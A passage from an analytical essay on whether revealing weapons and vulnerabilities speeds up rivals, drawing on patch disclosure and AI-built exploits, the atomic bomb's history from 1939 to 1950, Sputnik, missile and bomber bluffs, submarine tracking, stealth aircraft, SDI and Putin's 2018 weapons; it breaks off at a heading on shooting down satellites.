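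Earlier attacks do more damage if users are slow to install patches. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a 15-month analysis in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the months.

AI has since made it much cheaper to turn a patch into an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. This demonstration on a single product doesn't show how often criminals do the same. Still, it means that the private head start Anthropic gave to software makers needs to last until users have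 installed the fixes. If it ends when the vendor publishes the code, attackers with a much weaker model than Mythos Preview may exploit the flaws before users install the fixes.

### Secret alliances and conflict

Studies of patents and patches provide little evidence about war. According to bargaining theory, war is more likely when one side has hidden strength. This is hard to test across many cases because, by definition, outsiders didn't know about the strength. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested it in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016) by using secret alliances, which add to a state's strength without its opponents knowing. Historians can often identify these alliances later from the treaties.

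Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a study in which researchers found that conflict was more likely when a state's secret allies made it stronger than its opponent expected. They concluded that both sides' misplaced confidence was a significant cause of conflict.

The main doubt is whether the approaching conflict explains the alliance, since a government that expects a war, or plans to start one, has good reason to look for allies in secret. Some opponents may also have learned of an alliance through spies, and treaties that never came to light are missing from the data.

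Even if secrecy did make these conflicts more likely, it doesn't follow that the states should have revealed their allies. An opponent that learned of an alliance could have looked for an ally of its own or tried to break up the partnership.

### From firms to states

The patent studies are a fair guide to whether technical descriptions help others, but not to what states would do with them. Publication pushed inventors away from close copies. An inventor who reads that a competitor already has a patent usually gains nothing by making the same thing, because the competitor can sue. No court stops a government from copying a rival's missile, and a government may want precisely the weapon its rival has, so publication could easily encourage close copies of weapons.

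A company that understands a new chemical process may be able to use it within months, whereas a state that understands a weapon may still need years to build the factories and obtain the materials. Secrecy about methods matters less when building the factories takes longer than learning the methods. But a frightened government can spend far more on catching up than any company would, and it can ignore commercial losses. Because these differences have opposing effects, the 40% from the secrecy orders can't be applied to a weapons programme. The patent figures are also averages over thousands of mostly ordinary inventions, while governments worry about a few exceptional ones.

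Results about software apply well to cyber weapons, which often depend on the same flaws, but less well to other military capabilities. A software company can send one patch to millions of computers, but a navy that learns its submarines are too noisy has to refit them one at a time. A vendor can also run the researcher's code to confirm that the flaw is real, whereas a government usually has no such way to test what it hears about a rival's weapon.

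The AI lags measure how long companies take to match each other's test scores, which is closer to ordinary commercial imitation than to an arms race. A state that wants a particular military capability may not need the best general model, so it could reach its goal before its companies catch up on the public tests. A state with a comparable model might also still lack the data, computing power or trained staff to use it well.

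## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

Historians can trace who told whom about the atomic bomb, and what each government then did, more closely than for almost any other secret weapon. They have long had many of the American and British files, and since the late 1980s have also interviewed Soviet scientists and read much of what Stalin's advisers wrote to him. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project, described this evidence in *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018).

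### Warnings to home governments

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction would follow and release enormous energy. According to Badash (1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that this might lead to a bomb, though few people thought hard about what one would mean.

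Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted the American government to take the danger seriously, so he worked with Albert Einstein on a warning to President Roosevelt. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. The letter reached Roosevelt in mid-October, and he ordered his officials to act. They set up a committee, but Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that it did very little for months.

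A British warning had more effect. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, rather than tons of ordinary uranium. The government asked the MAUD committee, a group of six physicists, to check their paper, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940). The committee reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb would take roughly two to three years to build. Churchill decided to build one. American scientists saw the committee's report that summer, and in October Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to pursue the idea.

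Officials could do more with the British report than with Einstein's letter because the report specified a quantity of material, a way of producing it and a date that fell within the war. However, the war had also become more threatening since 1939, so by late 1941 Roosevelt might have acted even on a vaguer warning.

Not every home government responded this way. German physicists wrote to two ministries in April 1939. Germany started research but in effect decided against building a bomb. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to start a weapons programme (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Leading Moscow scientists strongly criticised the idea, and the Soviet Union had no bomb project until late 1942.

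The governments that did act tried to get the bomb first, which was largely what the scientists had asked for. Frisch and Peierls argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. They also wanted to keep their memorandum secret in case nobody in Germany had thought of the idea, as the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts. In this case, warning a government about a rival's possible weapon also gave it a reason to build one. Einstein regretted his part in this and said he would have "never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

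### The physicists' silence

Before he tried to alert Washington, Szilard tried to keep Germany from learning of the danger. In early 1939 he and a few friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to share results on chain reactions privately and delay publishing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to follow the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

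The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, the only other team doing the same experiment as the Columbia physicists, but Joliot refused. His group could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, and they needed to publish first to attract money for research on nuclear power. They had also read a news release wrongly reporting that Americans had already made their discovery public.

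On April 22, 1939, Joliot's group published an estimate that each uranium nucleus that split released between three and four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look realistic. Weart shows that the estimate prompted a British physicist to warn his government and German physicists to write to theirs, and that it may also have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. The paper thus helped start official research in at least Britain and Germany, which would soon be at war. But other laboratories were studying the same question, so the paper may have brought these programmes forward by only a few months.

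Attitudes changed in June 1940, as German troops defeated France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones without any help from the government. Fermi had already agreed to withhold his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore useful in a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

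Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library to see how foreign colleagues had reacted to a discovery he had made in 1940. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, he found that none of the fission researchers he knew of were still publishing in the journals. He concluded from their silence that other countries were secretly working on a bomb, and in 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists, officials and Stalin.

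The effect of these letters is uncertain. Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw wartime science, later recalled them as an essential reason for starting the Soviet programme, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. But the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him. The Soviet government also had better evidence from spies, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits the spies' reports with drawing its interest. Flyorov's reasoning confirms Bostrom's point that concealment can reveal the value of a secret, but the Soviet government would probably have started a project without his letters.

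### Bohr's case for telling Moscow

By 1944 the Americans and British were building the bomb together, and the Soviet Union was their ally against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had joined the project, argued that they should tell the Soviet government about the bomb before it was built. He expected the bomb to change relations between states, and he set out his concerns in the *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944).

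Accounts differ on how much Bohr wanted to share. CERN Courier says he proposed sharing the technology openly with all nations, as a basis for international control. In Holloway's account, the first step was simply to tell Stalin that the work was under way and ask how the countries should deal with the weapon after the war. Bohr hoped that governments would come to see the bomb as a common threat. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew openness was out of character for the Soviet Union but thought it essential to consult its leaders very early.

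Roosevelt listened sympathetically and suggested finding out what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park to keep the project in "the utmost secrecy". The text of their agreement appears in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* with one paragraph missing. The fuller text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Days later, Bush discussed the matter with General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project. Bush wrote in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that they saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret matters.

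Churchill objected on practical grounds, as he thought Stalin might thank the Allies for telling him about the bomb and then ask to send an expert to see it. The Hillsdale College Churchill Project argues that Roosevelt similarly worried that telling the Soviets about the bomb and then refusing to explain it would make Stalin more suspicious. An earlier agreement also required Britain and the United States to both consent before either could pass information to anyone else.

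Roosevelt and Churchill's silence protected less than it seemed to, because Stalin already knew part of what they were hiding. Roosevelt knew by September 1943 at the latest that Soviet spies had penetrated the American project, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Stalin would have learned little about the weapon from an admission, though he might have learned something about his allies' intentions. He also learned something about their intentions from their silence, since he knew that they were hiding the project from him.

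Bohr's belief in openness later attracted Soviet intelligence. In November 1945 Beria, the secret police chief who by then ran the Soviet bomb project, reported to Stalin that he had sent a group to Copenhagen to get information from Bohr. The group pretended to be looking for scientific equipment the Germans had stolen, according to the Wilson Center (1945) translation of his letter.

### A demonstration or an attack

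In June 1945 scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, advised the American government not to attack Japan with the bomb without warning. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many countries. Franck's group thought that a surprise attack would damage the trust needed for international control. They didn't expect a demonstration alone to stop rivals from building bombs. They predicted that without an agreement the arms race would begin no later than the morning after the demonstration, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report.

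A scientific panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised against demonstrating the bomb. Its members could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. Truman's advisers also feared that a failed explosion would do more harm than good (Girlando, 2026, *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre*).

The panel judged the demonstration mainly by its effect on Japan, while Franck's group cared more about its effect on the postwar world. Even if a demonstration in the desert had failed to make Japan surrender, it could have kept the Soviet Union from seeing its ally destroy a city without warning. But it would also have proved to Stalin that the bomb worked, so he would probably still have wanted one quickly.

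The two groups did agree that the Soviets should hear about the bomb before the United States used it. The panel recommended informing Russia, France and China of the progress before using the weapon and inviting suggestions for cooperation (quoted in The Diplomat's *What If the United States Had Told the Soviet Union*, 2016). The Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had convened to advise on atomic policy, agreed unanimously that the president should tell the Russians if a suitable opportunity arose.

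### What Truman said and what Stalin knew

On the evening of July 24, 1945, at the Potsdam conference, Truman strolled over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The first successful American test had taken place about a week earlier. Truman apparently didn't say that the weapon was atomic or suggest any talks about it. According to Gordin's *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, the American and British delegates watched from across the room and thought that Stalin might not have understood.

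Nobody wrote down the exchange at the time, and the memoirs conflict. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. The British foreign secretary remembered only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod. Soviet memoirs agree that Stalin took the remark as pressure. Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet commander, wrote that Stalin talked that evening about getting Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, to speed up the work.

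Stalin had understood. Soviet agents had sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941. Shortly before Potsdam, they reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about July 10 and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place a few days after that date, and the yield was about four times as large. Holloway has found no documents showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

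For years, however, this intelligence had led to only a modest Soviet programme. Nobody in Moscow acted on the MAUD report for nearly a year. German armies were approaching the city, and Beria suspected the information was too good to be true. In September 1942 Stalin approved a small research project. Two years later, Kurchatov was still complaining to Beria about weak support compared with the huge effort abroad. In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, early that year.

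The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme in response to Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the attack, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, including miners and construction workers, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

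Gordin concludes that Truman's remark appears to have accelerated the Soviet programme. This is plausible, but the evidence for what Stalin said that evening comes from memoirs, and the known decree came only after Hiroshima. The remark and the bombing were only 13 days apart, so historians can't cleanly separate their effects. One clue is that Stalin did not change the date for attacking Japan after Potsdam, but brought it forward by 48 hours after Hiroshima because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him.

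According to an article from the Wilson Center, Hiroshima and Nagasaki shocked Stalin less than one might suppose, since he already knew about the bomb. Holloway calls Hiroshima a shock and a surprise. These judgements are partly compatible. Stalin knew about the bomb, but he hadn't known that the Americans would use it so soon, and it was more destructive than Soviet officials had expected. The size of the Soviet programme before and after August 1945 suggests that the bombings affected his priorities much more than either the spies' reports or Truman's hint.

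### Publishing the method

Within days of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned it before the first test. According to Girlando, he defended it by arguing that Americans deserved an account after years of secrecy and that the report gave away nothing sensitive.

Readers could still build on the report. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used it as the starting point for a seminar and worked out more where their own knowledge allowed (Physics Today, 2012). By early 1946 they had turned their notes into a book-length manuscript.

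Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory who was spying for Moscow, had given the Soviet scientists more detailed information than the Smyth Report did. He had described the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb used that design. But Kurchatov had to hide the source of this information from most of his staff, many of whom believed that another Soviet group had done the work. He could give the published report to anyone, so it may have been useful even where it contained nothing new to Soviet intelligence.

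A shortage of uranium also held the Soviet project back. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough, and it found large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide discovered in a German town had saved a year on the first reactor. The test of August 1949 shocked the Americans, but Kurchatov had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947. Girlando cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union two years at most, and Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without it, though more slowly. The Smyth Report revealed much less about the design than espionage did, so it presumably saved less time.

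### Talks and tests after the war

In a memorandum of September 11, 1945, Stimson urged Truman to approach Moscow directly about controlling atomic weapons. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the United States went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He thought the offer had to come from the United States itself because the Soviets would not take one made through the United Nations seriously. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) reproduces part of the memorandum.

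Truman never properly tested this approach. According to Holloway, Moscow and Washington had no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of United Nations negotiations in June 1946, although they agreed to set up a UN commission. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb to apply political pressure, and Stalin expected him to. Stalin wanted his own bomb as soon as possible and meanwhile tried to deny the Americans any advantage by showing that they couldn't intimidate him.

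In July 1946, during those negotiations, the United States exploded two bombs among ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It invited each country in the talks to send two observers, and the Soviet Union sent the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov and a geologist. That year Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

The clearest Soviet use of what the observers saw came three years later, at the first Soviet test. Beria didn't fully trust his scientists, so he used the American demonstration to check that their bomb was real. He placed Meshcheryakov some kilometres from the test, and after the explosion he drove up to ask him whether it had looked like the one in 1946.

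### The hydrogen bomb

Soviet scientists knew early on that the Americans were studying a hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. In 1948, after Fuchs sent a report on this work, the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study possible designs. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in one of them, came up with a workable idea. In the summer of 1949 a conference of leading physicists recommended going ahead. Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did not act on the recommendation.

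At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. As soon as the news appeared, Beria asked Kurchatov and others for draft decrees. Stalin signed them when he received them in late February. In his covering letter, Beria called the weapon difficult and expensive but argued that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would have it.

The link between an announcement and a rival's decision is unusually clear here. The scientists' recommendation and the spies' reports had been available for months, but no order came until Truman's statement prompted one. However, the first Soviet atomic test had succeeded in the meantime, which removed Beria's reason for waiting, so he might have returned to the recommendation later in 1950 even without the statement.

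In 1949 an official committee of American scientists opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Sakharov disagreed with some Americans who thought, then and later, that the arms race might have stopped if their country had held back. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed on in either case. A review of Holloway's book in The Independent similarly concludes that Soviet research was advancing under its own momentum.

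Sakharov worked in the Soviet weapons programme, but in 1950 he was a junior member, judging what leaders he rarely or never met were thinking. Beria's months of inaction also suggest that the programme had less momentum than this account implies. Without Truman's announcement, the Soviet Union would probably still have built a hydrogen bomb, perhaps somewhat later.

An actual explosion had less effect than the announcement. In November 1952 the United States tested a device with a yield of ten megatons, hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Holloway describes a newly released memorandum, written after Stalin's death in 1953, which shows that Soviet officials didn't know the yield and weren't sure that the device was a hydrogen bomb. They paid the test only limited attention, though historians had long assumed that it alarmed Moscow. By the American tests of spring 1954, they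 had aircraft that could collect radioactive debris, and they recognised what had happened. Within two years they had tested a similar design of their own.

### Would earlier candour have changed Soviet behaviour?

Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's view that telling Stalin about the bomb early could have led to cooperation, but the Soviet evidence changed his mind. He now finds it very hard to imagine that Stalin would have seen the bomb as a common danger, and thinks Stalin would have wanted his own whatever the Americans told him. Stalin believed another great war was likely within 20 or 30 years, and he also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines.

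Soviet distrust also weakens Bohr's case. Beria doubted accurate information that his own agents had stolen, so he would hardly have trusted a voluntary American statement. Holloway suspects that Stalin might have taken even a polite announcement as a threat, because he would have learned from it that the United States had something he lacked.

Gordin's account suggests a further risk. If a brief hint at Potsdam led Stalin to speed up the bomb programme, a full explanation in 1944 could have led him to do so a year earlier. But the Soviet Union was still fighting Germany then and had no reliable supply of uranium, so an earlier order might have advanced the programme by only a few months.

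Bohr's supporters can reply that the Soviet archives don't show how Stalin would have reacted to a serious offer made while the alliance still worked, because they record his reaction after his allies had hidden the bomb from him and then used it without consulting him. The United States made no such offer in 1944 and ignored Stimson's advice in 1945. By the time negotiations opened in June 1946, Stalin's crash programme was ten months old, so the failure of those talks is weak evidence of how he would have responded two years earlier.

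Even so, Bohr's larger hopes depended on Stalin giving up or sharing control of a weapon he thought he needed, and on Truman and Byrnes no longer regarding the bomb as an American advantage. Holloway considers both very unlikely.

Holloway still thinks Truman should have followed the Interim Committee's advice. At Potsdam, Truman could have told Stalin that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb and knew the Soviets were too, that they intended to use theirs against Japan, and that the two countries would have to discuss the weapon after the war. He could have refused any request for technical details. Because Stalin already knew most of this, the United States would have lost little by telling him. Holloway doesn't think this would have stopped the Soviet bomb, but it might have reduced some of the mistrust the bomb left between the two countries.

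## Other weapons announced, demonstrated or hidden since 1955

When Truman told Stalin about a new weapon at Potsdam, Stalin already knew about the bomb. Later disclosures also often included information that rivals already had. To judge whether a disclosure mattered, it helps to know what the weapon's holder disclosed, what the rival already knew, what the rival did next, and how firmly the evidence links the disclosure to that response.

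### Sputnik

On July 29, 1955, President Eisenhower's press secretary announced that the United States would launch a scientific satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. Four days later a Soviet scientist told reporters in Copenhagen that his country would soon have one too.

Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket designer, had proposed a satellite in May 1954 and attached American writings on the subject, according to a history published by NASA. The announcement gave him a better argument. On August 30, 1955, a government commission approved his project despite objections from missile specialists, who feared it would delay their own work. The following February he described the American plans to Khrushchev and won his support. An international scientific body had already called for satellite launches in 1954, so Korolev might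 have succeeded anyway, but the announcement probably helped him do so sooner.

After hearing a false report that a missile test in Florida in September 1956 had been a failed attempt to launch a satellite, Korolev proposed a smaller satellite that he could finish earlier. He later brought its launch forward by two days in case the Americans launched theirs during a conference in Washington.

The Soviets gave plenty of notice that they would launch a satellite. In June 1957 a Soviet magazine printed the radio frequencies the satellites would use, but most such hints received little attention in the West outside the intelligence agencies, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes an official estimate of March 1957 that the Soviets could launch a satellite before the end of the year. In early July the CIA told the deputy secretary of defence that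 it might happen by mid-September.

Eisenhower believed the warnings but saw no reason to hurry. He wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles and to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries, which would later help American spy satellites. His administration therefore chose a rocket that still needed development over an Army proposal that promised a launch about a year earlier. One adviser, Nelson Rockefeller, had called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose", but Eisenhower did not think he was in a race, so a more precise warning would hardly have changed his mind.

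Eisenhower complained about the satellite in May 1956, and again a year later, when its estimated cost had risen from $20 million to $110 million. Both times he concluded that the United States could not abandon it, because his announcement had publicly committed the country to it.

The launch of Sputnik on October 4, 1957, shocked the American public. Many Americans had doubted a Soviet announcement in August about a successful long-range missile test, but the launch proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket. Soviet leaders were casual about the satellite until they saw the reaction abroad. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press then persuaded them to go ahead with a second one and forced Eisenhower to strengthen his own programme. The launch, which voters could follow on the radio, had more effect than months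 of earlier warnings to officials.

### A bluff and its exposure

In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its few new M-4 bombers over a Moscow air show in a way that made the fleet look much larger. Americans worried about a "bomber gap", and Congress voted extra money for bombers. American spy planes eventually showed that the gap did not exist. After Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted of a large missile force, and Americans feared a "missile gap" until satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles.

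In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, corrected the record by telling a meeting of business leaders that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could have used in striking first.

Khrushchev already knew how weak his missile force was, but he now learned that the Americans knew it too and were willing to say so. Mahnken sees a parallel between the dilemma of disclosing such knowledge and that of revealing one's own weapons, and says Kennedy called Khrushchev's bluff.

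Kennedy wanted to discourage Soviet pressure over West Berlin. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have endangered Western access to the city. He withdrew that deadline four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't have caused the retreat, although it may have discouraged him from setting another deadline.

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some historians connect this decision to Gilpatric's speech. The Soviet Union had many medium-range missiles but few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and placing some of them in Cuba was a quick way to reduce the imbalance he had made public. Others give more weight to Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba, which US-backed Cuban exiles had invaded in April 1961. Khrushchev may also have wanted to respond to the American missiles in Turkey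 and gain a stronger position over Berlin.

In his memoirs, Khrushchev gives the defence of Cuba as his main reason for sending missiles there, but he also mentions the balance of power. He could have had both motives. The decision came seven months after Gilpatric's speech, and the imbalance would have troubled him even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The speech probably made the problem more urgent by ending a bluff that had partly made up for the Soviet shortage of missiles, but no document shows how much the speech mattered.

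### Hunting missile submarines

The US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines for much of the 1960s and 1970s, and it hid this ability because the Soviets could have built quieter boats in response. Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. Microphones on the seabed detected them from hundreds of miles away, and quiet American submarines then trailed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes at least three collisions in 1970 alone between American submarines and the boats they were trailing. Each collision must have given the Soviets a clue that their submarines were being followed.

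The Soviets had a much better source in John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began spying for them in the late 1960s. During the 1970s the Soviet navy started keeping its missile submarines in "bastions", waters close to home where other ships and aircraft could protect them. The Soviets might have adopted this strategy without Walker's reports, because they were introducing submarines with missiles that could reach the United States from those waters. Holmes also points to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence.

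Analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, inferred the bastion strategy from Soviet writings, but many in the navy dismissed the idea. One admiral asked what the analysts were smoking, according to CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight*. After intercepted communications confirmed the analysts' conclusion, the navy wrote plans to attack the bastions into its Maritime Strategy of the 1980s, which it publicised.

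The publicity revealed less than it seemed to. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could already have inferred from official American statements that Soviet missile submarines were targets. By the 1980s the navy also had several ways to find them, including long sonar arrays towed by ships and temporary networks of microphones near the bastions. A Soviet countermeasure against one method would therefore have done less damage than in 1970. This fits Green and Long's argument that states reveal capabilities they can replace.

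Soviet opinion may have shifted in the same period. Through the 1970s Soviet writers maintained that submarines were becoming harder to find, but in the summer of 1982 they apparently began to expect effective means of hunting them sooner, and cited alleged American views, according to *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare*. American statements may have influenced them, but Walker was still supplying the Soviets with secrets, so it is hard to tell which source they believed.

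The threat may not have made Soviet leaders more cautious, even if they took it seriously. The political scientist Barry Posen feared they would see attacks on their missile submarines as the start of a nuclear war and might use nuclear weapons as a warning. In CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, he said the strategy's effects on deterrence were hard to know.

### Bombers built openly and in secret

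The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly. It was designed to fly low and fast beneath Soviet radar, and American strategists expected it to make the Soviets spend money on air defence instead of offensive weapons. In 1987 the US defence secretary estimated the Soviet cost of defending against American bombers at over $120 billion.

That figure came from an official who wanted Congress to pay for bombers, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the B-1. The Soviet Union had spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the early 1960s, as Mahnken notes, so much of the later spending probably continued an existing pattern. A clearer response came earlier, when the Soviets started two expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, to counter high-flying, supersonic American aircraft. Most of those aircraft never entered service, and the Soviet weapons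 were poorly suited to the low-flying bombers that the United States used instead.

The F-117 and B-2 were stealth aircraft, designed to be hard for radar to detect. The government kept much about them secret, although an American aviation magazine had reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for research on such an aircraft. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that stealth technology altered the military balance significantly, but he did not say that the Pentagon was building an operational aircraft. The government unveiled the F-117 only in November 1988, five years after it entered service, and first displayed the B-2 twelve days later.

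Domestic politics strongly influenced these dates. The Carter administration made its announcement during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism for cancelling an earlier version of the B-1. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics, waited until after the 1988 election. Since neither date depended on Soviet actions, a sudden change in Soviet behaviour afterwards would have been unusually good evidence that disclosure caused it. But Mahnken dates the main response to the years after the F-117 entered service, when the Soviet air-defence budget grew by 8% a year, and those years began before the official unveiling. Espionage, press reports and Brown's announcement therefore explain the response better than the 1988 ceremonies do.

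Disclosure did the Americans little harm because the Soviets could not respond quickly. US intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years. The American government knew this partly because one of its spies, Adolf Tolkachev, worked as a radar designer in Moscow. Few governments know this much about a rival's ability to counter a weapon when they decide whether to reveal it. Secrecy, on the other hand, added perhaps 10 to 15% to the cost of the B-2.

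### Missile defence and a rigged demonstration

In 1983 and 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor designed to destroy a nuclear warhead in flight by hitting it. The tests, called the Homing Overlay Experiment, were also part of a deception. The organisers planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had been hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth test the organisers removed the explosive but illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

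The Pentagon dropped the deception because, according to Mahnken, officials realised that they could hardly present the system as reliable after the early misses, and that the Soviets would think less of American technology in general if they discovered the bluff.

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. No such defence existed, so he was disclosing only an ambition. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his leaders treated the speech as a real threat and believed the United States had achieved another technological success. Many Americans later credited SDI with forcing the Soviet Union into a spending race it could not afford.

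Soviet records do not support that claim. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, studied the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who had worked on missile policy. He found that in 1985 the leadership approved a large package of research on missile defence and space weapons. Much of it consisted of projects that weapons designers already wanted to pursue, and most never got beyond early development. Soviet experts also concluded that they could overcome an American defence with decoys and other countermeasures that cost far less than the defence. Historians cannot attribute any great jump in Soviet military spending to SDI.

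The effect on negotiations is easier to see. The Soviets returned to arms talks in 1985 partly to restrict SDI, but it also prevented an agreement at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev would accept deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the United States confined SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a treaty on intermediate-range missiles to SDI, and the two leaders signed one that December. By then Soviet leaders had become less impressed by SDI and therefore more willing to compromise, as Soviet scientists, including Sakharov, had argued that it would not work well enough to justify holding up an agreement.

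### Putin's new nuclear weapons

On March 1, 2018, President Putin presented several new weapons in a televised speech with animations. They included Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; Avangard, a hypersonic glider that can manoeuvre on its way to a target; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Putin said nobody had listened to Russia's objections to American missile defences, and told his audience to listen now.

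The US government already knew about some of these weapons. Russian television had shown a drawing of the torpedo in 2015, supposedly by accident, and the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy had mentioned it a month before the speech. The same review proposed two new American sea-based nuclear weapons, which therefore can't have been a response to Putin's presentation. The United States did spend more on hypersonic weapons and on satellites to track them over the next few years, but Chinese missiles were at least as important a reason.

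Putin also did not obtain limits on missile defence. In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, for five years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, later called Golden Dome. That October, days after Russia announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon, Trump said the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". His energy secretary soon explained that this did not mean nuclear explosions. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

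At most, these events suggest that Putin's demonstrations made it easier for Americans who already wanted new weapons to argue for them. They don't show that his speech caused what followed. He gave it less than three weeks before a Russian presidential election, so impressing Washington may not have been his main aim.

### Shooting down satellites

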